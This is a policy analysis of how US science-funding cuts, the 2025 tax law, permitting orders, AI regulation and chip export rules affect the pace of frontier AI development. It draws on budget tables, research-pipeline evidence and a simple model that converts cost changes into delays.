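NSF justified its budget requests by citing limited federal money and the need to focus on technologies that give the country a strategic advantage. The 2027 request is about $4.8 billion below what Congress provided for 2026, a saving of less than 0.1% of federal spending. The next table compares NSF's 2025 plan with its 2027 request.

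| Item | 2025 plan | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of NSF | $8,826 million | $3,963 million | −55% |
| AI, across all directorates | $965 million | $655 million | −32% |
| Quantum information science | $365 million | $231 million | −37% |
| Computing directorate | $933 million | $346 million | −63% |
| New research grants | 5,800 | 2,100 | −64% |
| Graduate students supported | 40,200 | 13,000 | −68% |

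The administration's proposal would give AI priority over other fields, raising its share of NSF's budget from 11% to 17%. But AI funding would still fall by almost a third, and other areas of computing would lose much more. Those cuts could hurt AI too, since large models depend on research into chips, networks and software that NSF may not count as AI.

In September 2026, Brian Stone, who is running NSF while it has no director, added another reason in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, which says that industry and philanthropy play a growing role in both basic and applied research. This argument is stronger in AI than in most fields because one large company can spend more on AI in a week than NSF does in a year. However, NSF's 2027 request supports public funding for AI research so that the field is not "driven solely by near-term market forces". Whether the cuts would slow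 frontier labs depends on how much those labs still rely on university research.

In July 2026, the administration also pledged $5 billion to expand the use of AI in federally supported research, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). That is more than the entire 2027 request for NSF's regular budget. But much of the money could go to using AI to find new materials or drugs, rather than to finding better ways to build AI. On the day of the pledge, the White House's science adviser said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

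### The 2027 budget

The 2027 fiscal year began on October 1, 2026, without a final budget for NSF. The House Appropriations Committee had voted 32–28 in May to give NSF $7 billion, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). That would be a 20% cut, compared with the 55% cut the White House requested. On November 12, Senate leaders published a draft with a modest increase, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026).

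The temporary law that funds the government expires on December 11, so Congress must pass a full budget or another extension by then. NSF received nearly all of its usual budget in 2026 but made far fewer grants, so a larger budget for 2027 may not help universities much unless Congress also requires the agency to spend it. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that lawmakers had not yet agreed on such protections.

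## How university research reaches frontier AI

Universities still train most of the researchers who build frontier models, but companies now develop most of the methods and nearly all of the models. Cuts to university research would therefore affect the leading labs mainly by reducing the supply of researchers, mostly after 2030. By then, AI systems may do much of the work those researchers would have done.

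### Who builds the models and who writes the papers

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%), according to Stanford HAI. Universities built one on their own and five with companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that industry's share of the largest models had already risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The main reason is the cost of computing power.

These shares measure who can pay for a training run, but a company can build a model from ideas developed elsewhere. Academia produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. But companies have also become more secretive, releasing 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. Citation counts therefore probably overstate universities' contribution to the frontier, while model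 counts understate it.

University research can reach a frontier lab in three ways. The lab can hire people a university trained, use a method university researchers published, or adopt a tool or test they built.

### Trained people

*Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) tracked 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates at 20 top US universities between 2014 and 2018. Its figures imply that about 58% took a first job in industry and 36% went to a "top" AI employer. The "top" group includes Disney and Wells Fargo as well as Google and Nvidia, so it is too broad to represent frontier AI developers. MIT Sloan reports that roughly 70% of people with AI doctorates now take jobs in private industry, up from 20% two decades earlier.

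Just over half of the graduates in the study had come from abroad, judging by where they earned their first degree. Of those from lower-income Asian countries, nearly all from India and China, 51% started at a top employer, compared with 26% of Americans. Internships explain part of this difference. They let a company that can't judge a degree from an unfamiliar Chinese university watch the student work for a summer, and students often get them through a professor's contacts. Fry and Glennon warn that fewer foreign students, fewer foreign professors or less joint work with companies could each cut off this route to top employers at a different stage.

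There is little data on the frontier labs. Sánchez Baquedano (2025) reported in *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* that the ten universities supplying the most OpenAI staff are all American, with Stanford and the University of California at the top. According to a leaked list that Meta did not confirm, about 75% of the 44 people on its superintelligence team in July 2025 held doctorates. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* adds that 40% had come from OpenAI and 20% from Google DeepMind. If the list is accurate, universities trained most of the team, but Meta hired most of it from other AI companies.

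A doctorate is not essential. In Stanford HAI's data, 42% of leading AI authors and inventors in the United States have one and another 34% have a master's degree. Public universities train most of the country's AI-relevant PhD graduates, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), which the Biden administration published in its last week. Most of these universities have less private money than Stanford or MIT to replace grants lost to the cuts.

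### Published methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on where methods come from. It lists 36 methods that Meta used to train Llama 3 or that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. Both companies had described their training in unusual detail. Barnett attributes 29 of the methods to industry and seven to academia, and four of those seven came from the United States.

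| Academic method | First paper | Country | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | February 2014 | US | Gives groups of threads on a chip different jobs |
| Byte-pair encoding | August 2015 | UK | Splits text into words and parts of words |
| AdamW | November 2017 | Germany | Sets how far each training step changes the model |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | UK | Keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range |
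| FlashAttention | May 2022 | US | Speeds up the Transformer's main operation |
| Context parallelism | October 2023 | US | Spreads one long text over many chips |
| Annealing on high-quality data | May 2024 | US | Ends training on the best data |

The academic share seems to have fallen, from three of the six methods from before 2019 to four of the 30 since then. But the early group is small, and DeepSeek often cites its own work, which inflates the recent industry count.

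Barnett also credits each method in the catalog to the paper that introduced it, which leaves out earlier work. Google researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, but they built on an attention mechanism that Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal published in 2014. Barnett counts a method for running models with 8-bit numbers as industry work, although the paper's lead author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. The academic share is therefore probably somewhat above one in five.

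The catalog covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) also covers later stages, and credits Google with 14 of 26 innovations in the largest language models, OpenAI with five and Meta with three. It leaves out methods with only academic authors, so its count can't show the universities' share.

A simple count also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many methods separately and found that most gave small gains that did not change with scale. Together, these methods improved efficiency less than tenfold, about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computing power. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, above all the Transformer. A university that can afford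 only small experiments may not realize it has found such a method.

### FlashAttention, from a grant to Llama

The FlashAttention method spread quickly once researchers published it. A Transformer compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so a text of 8,000 pieces needs 64 million comparisons. Older software wrote the whole table of results to the chip's main memory and then read it back, which left the chip idle much of the time. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory and never stores the whole table. The results are the same, apart from rounding. In the original tests, it trained the small language model GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a widely used alternative.

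| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | NSF begins funding "Beyond Sparsity", a project on faster matrix calculations at Stanford and the University at Buffalo |
| May 2022 | Tri Dao, a Stanford doctoral student, and four colleagues publish FlashAttention, crediting that grant along with NIH, Army, Navy and company money |
| February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA, which it trained with code that uses part of the method |
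| March 2023 | PyTorch, the software most AI developers use, includes FlashAttention |
| July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1, close to the frontier at the time |

The paper came out about four years after the grant, and a major company's model used the method nine months later. If that pattern held, the effect of a grant that NSF failed to make in 2025 would appear around 2030. Other methods take longer. Stanford researchers described warp specialization in 2014, in work on simulating combustion, and DeepSeek used it in a leading model almost 11 years later.

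Industry might also have found something similar without Stanford. When an academic paper is never written, the loss is often the delay until someone else has the idea. Two Google researchers, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, published a way to save memory in the same operation in December 2021, five months before FlashAttention. Their method did not bring the same gain in speed, but someone at Google or Nvidia would probably have achieved that within a year or two because it saves so much money.

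### Tools and tests

Labs also use software and tests that began in universities. Philippe Tillet developed Triton, a language for programming AI chips, as a doctoral student at Harvard. He published it in 2019 and then joined OpenAI, which released its own version in 2021. A Berkeley group released vLLM in 2023 to let one chip serve many users of a model at once. Princeton researchers built SWE-bench the same year to test whether a model can fix real software bugs, and OpenAI published a cleaned-up version in 2024. A good test can speed up progress because it gives developers a score to improve.

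No one seems to have counted how many of the labs' tools came from universities, so this route is the hardest to assess. It may also be the least exposed to federal cuts. The vLLM team credited gifts from companies including Google and Microsoft, which had an interest in cheaper ways to run models.

### What public research has returned in other fields

Economists have found large returns to public research in general, usually after a long delay. In 1991, Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 76 large American firms. The firms said that about 11% of their new products from 1975 to 1985 would have been substantially delayed without recent academic research. The figure was 27% for drug makers and 11% in information processing. On average, about seven years passed between the research and the product. In 1990, James Adams compared academic papers with productivity in manufacturing industries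 and estimated a lag of about 20 years. His estimate is longer partly because he measured the time until research affected a whole industry, while Mansfield measured the time until a product was first sold.

In a 2023 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens tried to isolate the causal effect of government research funding on productivity. They studied large changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including NSF and NIH. They found that increases in nondefense research raised business productivity, but the effect became clear only after about eight years. They estimated a return of 150% to 300% and attributed about a quarter of postwar productivity growth to government-funded research. They lowered both estimates somewhat in a later version.

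Two other studies are more useful for the question of frontier AI because they separate the routes by which university research reaches companies. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and colleagues found in 2023 that established companies changed their own research when new academic knowledge reached them through a newly hired PhD scientist or a university invention, but barely responded to the knowledge alone. Tania Babina and colleagues, also in 2023, studied sudden federal cuts in narrow research fields and found that researchers in those fields published less and started fewer high-tech companies. Private money replaced part of the lost funding, but the results were less open and more often belonged to the companies that funded the research.

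The finding that people matter probably applies to AI too, since it fits how the labs hire. The finding on private money probably does as well, given how many AI professors already work with companies. The long lags apply less well, because a new drug needs years of trials, while an AI lab can test a method within days of reading the paper. Stanford HAI found that most AI patents receive their first citation within two to three years.

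A 200% return is an average across vaccines, satellites and the internet, and it measures benefits to the whole economy. It can't be used to estimate how many months a 20% cut in computing grants would add to the development of the next frontier model. AI companies also do a great deal of basic research, unlike companies in most fields, so they can fill more of the gap.

### Why the labs may not notice for years

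The leading labs already employ experienced researchers and can hire more from each other and the rest of the technology industry. They also train people themselves. Pasricha's *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies* found that many leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had worked in Google's research teams. Much of the labs' growth is outside research. According to Epoch AI, sales and related jobs are now the largest category of openings at OpenAI (28%) and Anthropic (31%).

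A smaller intake of graduates changes the total number of researchers slowly. Suppose 10,000 people in the United States can do frontier research, 1,000 new graduates join them each year and 500 leave. After five years there are 12,500. If the intake falls by 20%, there are 11,500, or 8% fewer. The richest labs could outbid other employers for these researchers, so their own loss would be smaller than 8%. A cut in 2025 mostly affects students who would have graduated from about 2030, so the total would not be 8% lower until about 2035.

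American labs also benefit from research that the US government doesn't fund. Three of the seven academic methods in Barnett's catalog came from the UK and Germany, and American companies could use them for free. Foreign labs can likewise use American research, as DeepSeek did with warp specialization. Epoch AI points out that when rich and poor labs both adopt a method, the gap in computing power between them stays the same. Cuts to openly published research could therefore slow frontier progress a little everywhere without changing the American lead over China much.

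### Why the loss could still be large

Few people can improve a frontier model, and Fortune (2026) reported that even the best-funded companies had struggled to hire and keep them. The leaked list implies that Meta took 18 people from OpenAI, which may speed up Meta and slow down OpenAI. Only people new to the field increase the total, and most of the strongest come from doctoral programs.

Universities also develop ideas that no company would have waited for. In the late 1970s the Air Force funded research at the University of Massachusetts, where Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began developing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022, and labs have since used it to teach models to reason. If public funders had dropped the subject in 1985 because it had produced nothing useful, nobody would know what had been lost.

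Universities may matter more as companies publish less, because a method published by Berkeley researchers can help every lab, whereas only OpenAI benefits from a method it keeps secret. Heath (2026) described a San Francisco meeting of AI researchers who worried that talent, computing power and data were becoming concentrated in a few closed labs.

These arguments are good reasons to fund universities, but they don't show that the cuts have slowed frontier AI yet, or will by 2028. Experiments are also outgrowing university budgets. Half of the methods in Barnett's catalog needed no more than eight H100 chips, which a well-equipped university group can afford, and FlashAttention needed less. But the amount of hardware used to develop new methods has roughly doubled every year. If the trend continues, a typical new method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Universities would then find fewer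 of the important methods even with full funding, unless someone gave them far more computing power.

### When AI does the research

In 2026 the startup Weco AI had a Claude model repeatedly rewrite the code of an AI research agent, in 100 steps over eight days without human help. The final agent beat the version that people had spent two years tuning, and it also did better on tests not used in the process. A lab might otherwise give this kind of engineering to a recent graduate. This is only one experiment, and a computer could check the score automatically, which makes a task much easier to automate.

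How much AI makes up for the loss of future researchers depends on whether it replaces researchers or makes each of them more productive. In the example above, the cuts left 11,500 researchers instead of 12,500. If AI doubles each person's output, total output is still 8% lower than it would have been without the cuts. If AI instead does the work of another 50,000 researchers, losing 1,000 people lowers the total by only 1.6%. The Weco result fits the second case better because no one was directing the AI as it worked, but most research at the labs in 2026 still combined people and AI.

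One reason to expect little effect on the labs is that the missing doctoral students would not have graduated until the early 2030s. If AI can do most research work by then, their absence will matter little to the frontier, though it could still matter to a university, a hospital or a smaller company. If progress in automating research stalls, those students would have been about as valuable as their predecessors.

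AI could also soften the effect of the cuts on universities. A professor who can fund two students instead of four could give some of the programming and experiments to AI agents, but she would need to pay for the agents and for the chips to run the experiments. Once AI can propose and program thousands of experiments, computing power also determines how many the labs can run, so a tariff on servers would slow the labs more than a shortage of graduates would.

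## Measures meant to speed AI development

The July 2025 tax law was probably the most valuable of these measures to AI companies. It let the largest ones postpone or avoid tens of billions of dollars in tax, but little evidence suggests that it led them to build much more. The orders on permits and AI rules mostly dealt with requirements that had not delayed frontier training. Looser export rules gave Nvidia more potential customers when American developers were already competing for its chips.

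### What the tax law changed

A company pays federal income tax at 21% on its revenue minus its deductions. When it buys a server, tax rules determine how soon it can deduct the price. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), companies could deduct 40% of the price of equipment immediately in 2025 and the rest over several years. The immediate share would have fallen to 20% in 2026 and zero in 2027.

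The new law permanently restored immediate expensing, which lets companies deduct the full price of equipment in the first year. It covers equipment acquired after January 19, 2025, nearly six months before the law passed. Quartz reported that servers, network equipment and cooling equipment qualify. The buildings that house them generally don't, because the law's new rule for buildings covers only those used to make physical products.

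The law also let companies once again deduct the full cost of domestic research, including software development, in the year they spend the money, starting January 1, 2025. Since 2022, they had had to spread these deductions over five years. Under the old rule, a startup that had $1 billion in revenue and spent all of it on research could deduct only $100 million in the first year, because the five-year period began halfway through that year. It would have owed $189 million in tax despite making no profit, while under the new law it would owe nothing.

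### What expensing is worth on $1 billion of servers

At a 21% tax rate, deducting $1 billion saves a profitable company $210 million under either set of rules. Immediate expensing only lets the company get the saving sooner. The table uses the standard five-year schedule for computers, which runs over six calendar years, and an 8% interest rate.

| Year of purchase | First-year saving, old rules | First-year saving, new rules | Extra cash in first year | Value of getting it early |
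|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $109 million | $210 million | $101 million | $16 million |
| 2026 | $76 million | $210 million | $134 million | $21 million |
| 2027 | $42 million | $210 million | $168 million | $26 million |

A company that bought the servers in 2026 would pay $134 million less tax that year and $134 million more over the next five. The delay is in effect an interest-free loan from the government, and it would save the company about $21 million, or 2.1% of the servers' price. If the company spent that money on more servers, it would gain about five days of scaling at the usual fivefold yearly growth.

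The loan is worth more to a company that can't borrow elsewhere. If such a company spent the whole $134 million on servers, it would have 13% more of them that year, equal to about four weeks of growth. It would repay the loan later through higher taxes, but if its purchases kept growing, it could cover each repayment with a larger new loan.

A company without taxable profits has to save the deduction for later years. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent much of their computing power, so they benefit from the deduction for servers mainly if their cloud suppliers pass on some of the savings. Google and Meta own many of their servers and benefit directly.

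Another change helped data center companies that rely on debt. The law lets a company deduct interest only up to 30% of its earnings. From 2022, companies had to subtract depreciation from earnings before calculating that limit, but they no longer do. For a data center company with $1 billion of earnings before depreciation and $800 million of depreciation, the limit rises from $60 million to $300 million.

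Together, expensing and interest deductions can turn the tax on an investment into a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the effective tax rate on corporate equipment bought entirely with debt fell from −10.7% to −21.2%. Batchelder (2026), in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, argued that such a subsidy can make an investment profitable after tax even if it loses money before tax. Investors may therefore have been right to reject some of the additional data centers had there been no subsidy.

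### What the companies saved

Three of the largest buyers of AI servers reported much lower taxes after the law passed, even though their profits before tax had grown.

| Company | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Federal income tax paid in cash | $7.6 billion (2024) | $2.8 billion (2025) |
| Meta | Current federal income tax | $9.6 billion (2024) | $2.8 billion (2025) |
| Microsoft | Current income tax | $14.1 billion (fiscal 2025) | $2.5 billion (fiscal 2026) |

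The Microsoft figures come from Faler (2026), *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*. The law doesn't explain all of these declines, because the companies were buying far more equipment, which would have increased their deductions under the old rules too. Amazon described the faster deductions as a short-term benefit that doesn't change how much tax it ultimately pays (PYMNTS, *Amazon Leverages New Tax Laws to Fuel AI Buildout*).

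*How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) adds up the tax savings that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla disclosed for 2025. The companies saved $15.3 billion through accelerated depreciation and $13.8 billion through research expensing. Much of the research saving came from deductions left over from earlier years, which the law let companies take sooner. Those deductions gave the companies cash but could not have encouraged research they had already done.

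The Wall Street Journal's *Cash Windfall From Trump's Tax Law Is Starting to Show Up* reported a research firm's higher estimate of $148 billion in cash savings at 369 large companies. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft accounted for 38% of the savings, or about $56 billion.

A minimum tax from 2022 can reduce these savings. It requires the largest companies to pay at least 15% of the profits they report to shareholders, with some exceptions. Meta expected to lose about $16 billion of its savings from the new law to this tax, according to Wamhoff and Gardner. The Treasury then loosened the minimum tax, and Meta told investors in April 2026 that this change alone had saved it billions of dollars, Faler reported.

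### Whether the savings raised investment

No study appears to have isolated the law's effect on AI companies, but several have estimated its effect on business investment in general. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the law lowered the yearly cost of using business equipment and buildings by 2.2%. It multiplied this by a range of past responses to such changes to estimate a 0.7% to 2.0% increase in investment. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) estimated a 1.5% increase from the main business provisions.

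The same method gives a slightly larger effect for corporate equipment, whose cost fell by 2.5%. If AI companies responded like other businesses, they would have bought about 0.8% to 2.3% more equipment. On $800 billion of spending, that would be $6 billion to $18 billion, or two to five days of scaling. AI companies may respond less than other businesses because they are competing to build the best model, or more because they are running short of cash.

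Supporters of expensing expect a much larger effect. In FREOPP's *The most pro-growth component of tax reform*, the economist Jonathan Hartley described a study of the 2017 tax law that he wrote with Joshua Rauh and Kevin Hassett, who was then President Trump's chief economic adviser. The Congressional Research Service questioned the study's results. The study treated the law as making power plants and power lines 10% cheaper to own, but the Service found that the law made them 1% more expensive because regulated utilities had lost expensing. Investment in power structures grew after 2017, so this error could have made the law look more effective than it was.

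Foster, McClure and colleagues (2026) reported in *Did the OBBB Affect Firms' Plans for 2026?* that 17% of the ordinary firms surveyed had raised their planned investment because of the law, while 78% had not considered it or expected no change. A handful of companies do most of the AI spending, so a survey like this could easily miss their response.

The timing suggests the law did not start the AI boom. Early in 2025, Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion that year, Alphabet $75 billion and Amazon over $100 billion. Private investment in the United States grew by 7.1% in the first quarter and 4.4% in the second, then by only 1.0% in the third, the first full quarter after the law, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). The slowdown doesn't prove the law had no effect, because companies had rushed to import equipment before the tariffs and may have invested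 early in expectation of the tax cut.

The richest companies also had cash to spare in 2025. Alphabet raised its capital spending from $52.5 billion to $91.4 billion and still spent $45.4 billion buying back its own shares, so it could have bought more servers without a tax cut (Alphabet, 2026). Even the White House's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Is Igniting an American Business Boom* (2025) includes the example of an equipment rental company that used its tax savings to buy back another $400 million of its shares.

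The law probably matters more in 2026, when the five largest companies' capital spending is likely to exceed their operating cash flow. Amazon had only $11.2 billion of free cash flow in 2025 because its purchases of property and equipment rose by $50.7 billion. A company in that position has to borrow a dollar for every extra dollar of tax it pays. But Amazon's federal tax payments fell by roughly $5 billion, only about a tenth of the increase in its purchases.

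Some Democrats want to end expensing for AI data centers. In an August white paper (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), Senator Ron Wyden argued that demand is so strong that companies need no special incentive to build them. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, countered that ending expensing would discourage some projects and push others abroad. They estimated that a similar proposal by Senator Mark Warner would raise $29.9 billion over ten years but slightly lower tax revenue by the end of that period, because it mostly changes when companies pay.

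Expensing also adds to the federal deficit. Gale, Page and colleagues (2026) estimate in *One Big Beautiful Bill?* that restoring this and other business provisions of the 2017 law will cost $772 billion over ten years. If the extra borrowing pushes up interest rates, data center developers that rely on debt will lose part of what they gained from expensing.

### The larger credit for chip factories

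The tax law also raised the federal credit for chip factories from 25% to as much as 35% of the investment. The higher rate applies to projects that begin operating after December 31, 2025, and companies can take the credit as a cash payment, according to BDO's *Section 48D Credit Opportunities for Semiconductor Manufacturing and Production Equipment Companies* (2026). If the full cost of a $20 billion factory qualified, the company would get $7 billion instead of $5 billion. The company would keep the extra $2 billion because the credit, unlike expensing, lowers its total tax.

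Some of that money goes to factories that companies had already started, since a factory begun in 2023 and opened in 2026 gets the higher rate. The credit gives companies a stronger reason to start new factories soon, because it excludes any whose construction begins after December 31, 2026 (PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*). The law also lets companies deduct the cost of many new factory buildings immediately, which lowered the yearly cost of using them by 15.5%, according to the Congressional Research Service.

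The higher cost of making chips in the United States is a real obstacle, and the credit reduces it. But new factories take years to build, so the credit could not have increased the supply of AI chips by the end of 2026, except perhaps by leading a company to finish an existing project sooner.

### Permits and federal land

President Trump's permitting order of July 23, 2025, covers large AI data centers and the power equipment that serves them. A project generally qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power or if its developer has committed at least $500 million. The president told agencies to exempt more of these projects from environmental review, speed up permits under pollution laws, and offer developers federal land.

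These changes could help some projects within months, but most AI data centers need few federal permits. A developer building on private land usually needs zoning approval from a city or county, a state air permit for its generators and a grid connection from a utility. Federal environmental review normally applies only if the project uses federal land or money, or needs a federal permit, such as one to fill a wetland.

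A change to air permits may have been more useful. Companies generally can't begin building a major source of air pollution without a permit, which can take a year or more to get. In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency said it would let companies start on parts of a site that emit no pollution. A developer could then build its computer halls while the state reviewed its gas turbines. This could save months if the permit was the last thing delaying construction, but not if the turbines were late.

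The Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It had earlier aimed to start operations there by the end of 2027. In January 2025, President Biden had ordered agencies to lease land for AI data centers, but with clean energy conditions that President Trump dropped. Federal land can be valuable if it already has strong power lines. However, xAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene are on private land, so developers did not need federal land to build the largest sites of 2026.

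The wait for a grid connection is a bigger obstacle. In October 2025, the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to speed up connections for large users. The department suggested that connection studies could take as little as 60 days for users that agree to cut their demand when the grid is under strain. A faster study can save time if paperwork is causing the delay, but the utility may still wait years for a transformer. The administration was also slowing wind and solar projects that could have supplied some of the power.

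The permitting order can't force a county to accept a data center, and local opposition has grown. A July 2026 Politico poll that Faler cites found that more Americans opposed data centers than supported them, the reverse of a result from earlier that year.

The administration's nuclear orders and the Genesis Mission are longer-term measures.

### Repealing and blocking AI rules

On his first day back in office, President Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 order on AI. That order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, how they protected the model and what their safety tests found. The repeal took effect immediately and saved the labs some paperwork, but the order had not required them to get permission to train or release a model. The repeal also ended Biden's instructions to make it easier for AI experts to get visas, and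 those instructions could have helped the labs hire.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists more than 90 steps for federal agencies, from training electricians to encouraging open models. It provided no money and had no legal force, so any effect depended on what agencies did later. The president signed the permitting order and two others alongside the plan. One promotes exports of American AI systems. The other adds a condition for labs selling to federal agencies, whose models must meet standards of truthfulness and political neutrality.

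The House version of the 2025 tax bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a revised version of that provision. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed a weaker measure, an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so it could have an effect only if a court ruled against a state or a state backed down.

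The most important state law on frontier models at the time was California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't limit computing power or require approval before training. Complying costs a company like Anthropic very little compared with what it spends on computing.

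The administration has a better argument about future laws. State legislators proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a developer could face conflicting rules or a state that required approval for new models. Blocking such a law could prevent a delay. President Trump's order also called for a national law to override state AI rules, but that proposal largely exempted state rules on data centers, which are more likely than SB 53 to delay a training site.

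### Chip exports

Export rules affect US frontier scaling indirectly, by changing who can buy a limited supply of chips and how much Nvidia and other chip companies earn.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues worldwide limits on AI chip exports, due to take effect in May |
| April 2025 | Trump administration requires a license to sell Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China |
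| May 13, 2025 | Commerce Department drops the worldwide limits two days before companies had to comply |
| July–August 2025 | Administration allows H20 sales and asks for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia can sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | Commerce Department sets the conditions for those sales |

The worldwide limits would have left 18 close allies mostly free to buy chips, capped sales to most other countries and kept the near-ban on sales to China. American cloud companies that wanted broad permission to build abroad would have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The administration argued that the limits would burden American companies and push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers. The limits never took effect, so dropping them did not remove any restriction that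 companies had faced in 2024.

The federal government made large AI projects in the Persian Gulf easier. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI and its partners also planned a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. American labs that rent computers in the Gulf can still use the chips there, and may get electricity sooner than at home, but they lose access to any chips that Gulf companies use for their own models.

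Nvidia argues that foreign sales help the United States by paying for research and keeping customers on American technology. More orders can also lead TSMC and memory makers to build more capacity. This is a good argument over several years, especially if chip suppliers doubt that American demand will last. It is weaker for 2025 and 2026 because Nvidia did not lack money in those years. In August 2025, its board approved another $60 billion in share buybacks.

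Some American buyers worried that exports would leave them with fewer chips. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported a bill that would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to Americans before selling them to China. The Senate included a version in its defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying its sales abroad did not deprive American customers of chips.

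Making H200s for China could leave American developers with fewer newer chips if the inputs those chips share are in short supply. The H200 and the more powerful B200 use similar high-speed memory and closely related TSMC production processes. Four H200s need roughly as much of that memory as three B200s, but the three B200s are about 1.7 times as powerful in total, by the performance score in the export rules. If memory is the bottleneck, every four H200s that Nvidia makes for China could mean three fewer B200s for American developers. Those developers lose almost nothing if Nvidia exports H200s that it has already made and that they no longer want.

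The Commerce Department tried to prevent such losses with a January 2026 rule. The rule limits a chip's sales to China to half of its sales in the United States, and requires the seller to certify that exports won't delay American orders. The certification requirement is hard to enforce because Nvidia plans production many months ahead and outsiders can't easily tell what it would otherwise have made.

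Permission to sell H200 chips to China had almost no effect at first. Nvidia told investors in late February 2026 that it had not yet earned any revenue from these sales, partly because the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying. Until sales became large, they could neither finance much new supply nor divert many chips from American developers.

### Investments the government announced

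The White House also takes credit for trillions of dollars of promised investment, some of it for projects that companies had already planned. President Trump hosted the announcement of the $500 billion Stargate venture on January 21, 2025, but builders had started work on its first site, in Abilene, in June 2024. Microsoft published its $80 billion plan for data centers on January 3, 2025, before Trump took office.

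Other investment pledges included expected sales. In April 2025, Nvidia said it would produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years with partners such as TSMC and Foxconn. The White House listed this as a $500 billion investment by Nvidia, but most of the figure was the value of chips and servers that Nvidia's customers would buy. Those customers may have counted the same machines in their own pledges.

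*The AI Boom Is Being Fueled by Imports—and Free Trade* (Lincicome, Carrillo Obregon and Smitson, 2026) attributes part of the boom to the Trump administration's exemption of AI equipment from its own tariffs.

Better evidence would come from a company that changed the size, date or location of a project after a policy changed and could explain why. TSMC's additional $100 billion commitment comes closest, though the company had other reasons to expand. A data center that opened early because a federal agency issued a permit sooner might be comparable, but no frontier developer appears to have named one.

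## Weighing the slowing measures against the speeding ones

By December 2026, the tariffs in force had probably delayed frontier scaling by one to two weeks, and the tax law had probably brought it forward by three to nine days. The difference is too small to detect in an industry that more than doubles its supply of computing power every year. The restrictions on researchers and science funding are harder to weigh because most of their effects come later, and nobody can say with much confidence how many months of delay they will cause.

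### Turning a cost increase into a delay

Suppose equipment costs rise by a fraction c and budgets stay fixed. The same money then buys 1/(1 + c) as much computing power. If computing power grows g-fold a year, growth makes up the loss after this many months, where ln is the natural logarithm:

delay = 12 × ln(1 + c) / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a 4% cost increase delays growth by about half a month, and the 15.6% increase that CCIA forecast for a broad chip tariff delays it by about two months.

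The result depends on which growth rate goes into the formula. The record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Delay from a 4% cost increase | Delay from a 15.6% cost increase |
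|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 16 days | 58 days |
| Largest single data center | 3.3-fold | 12 days | 45 days |
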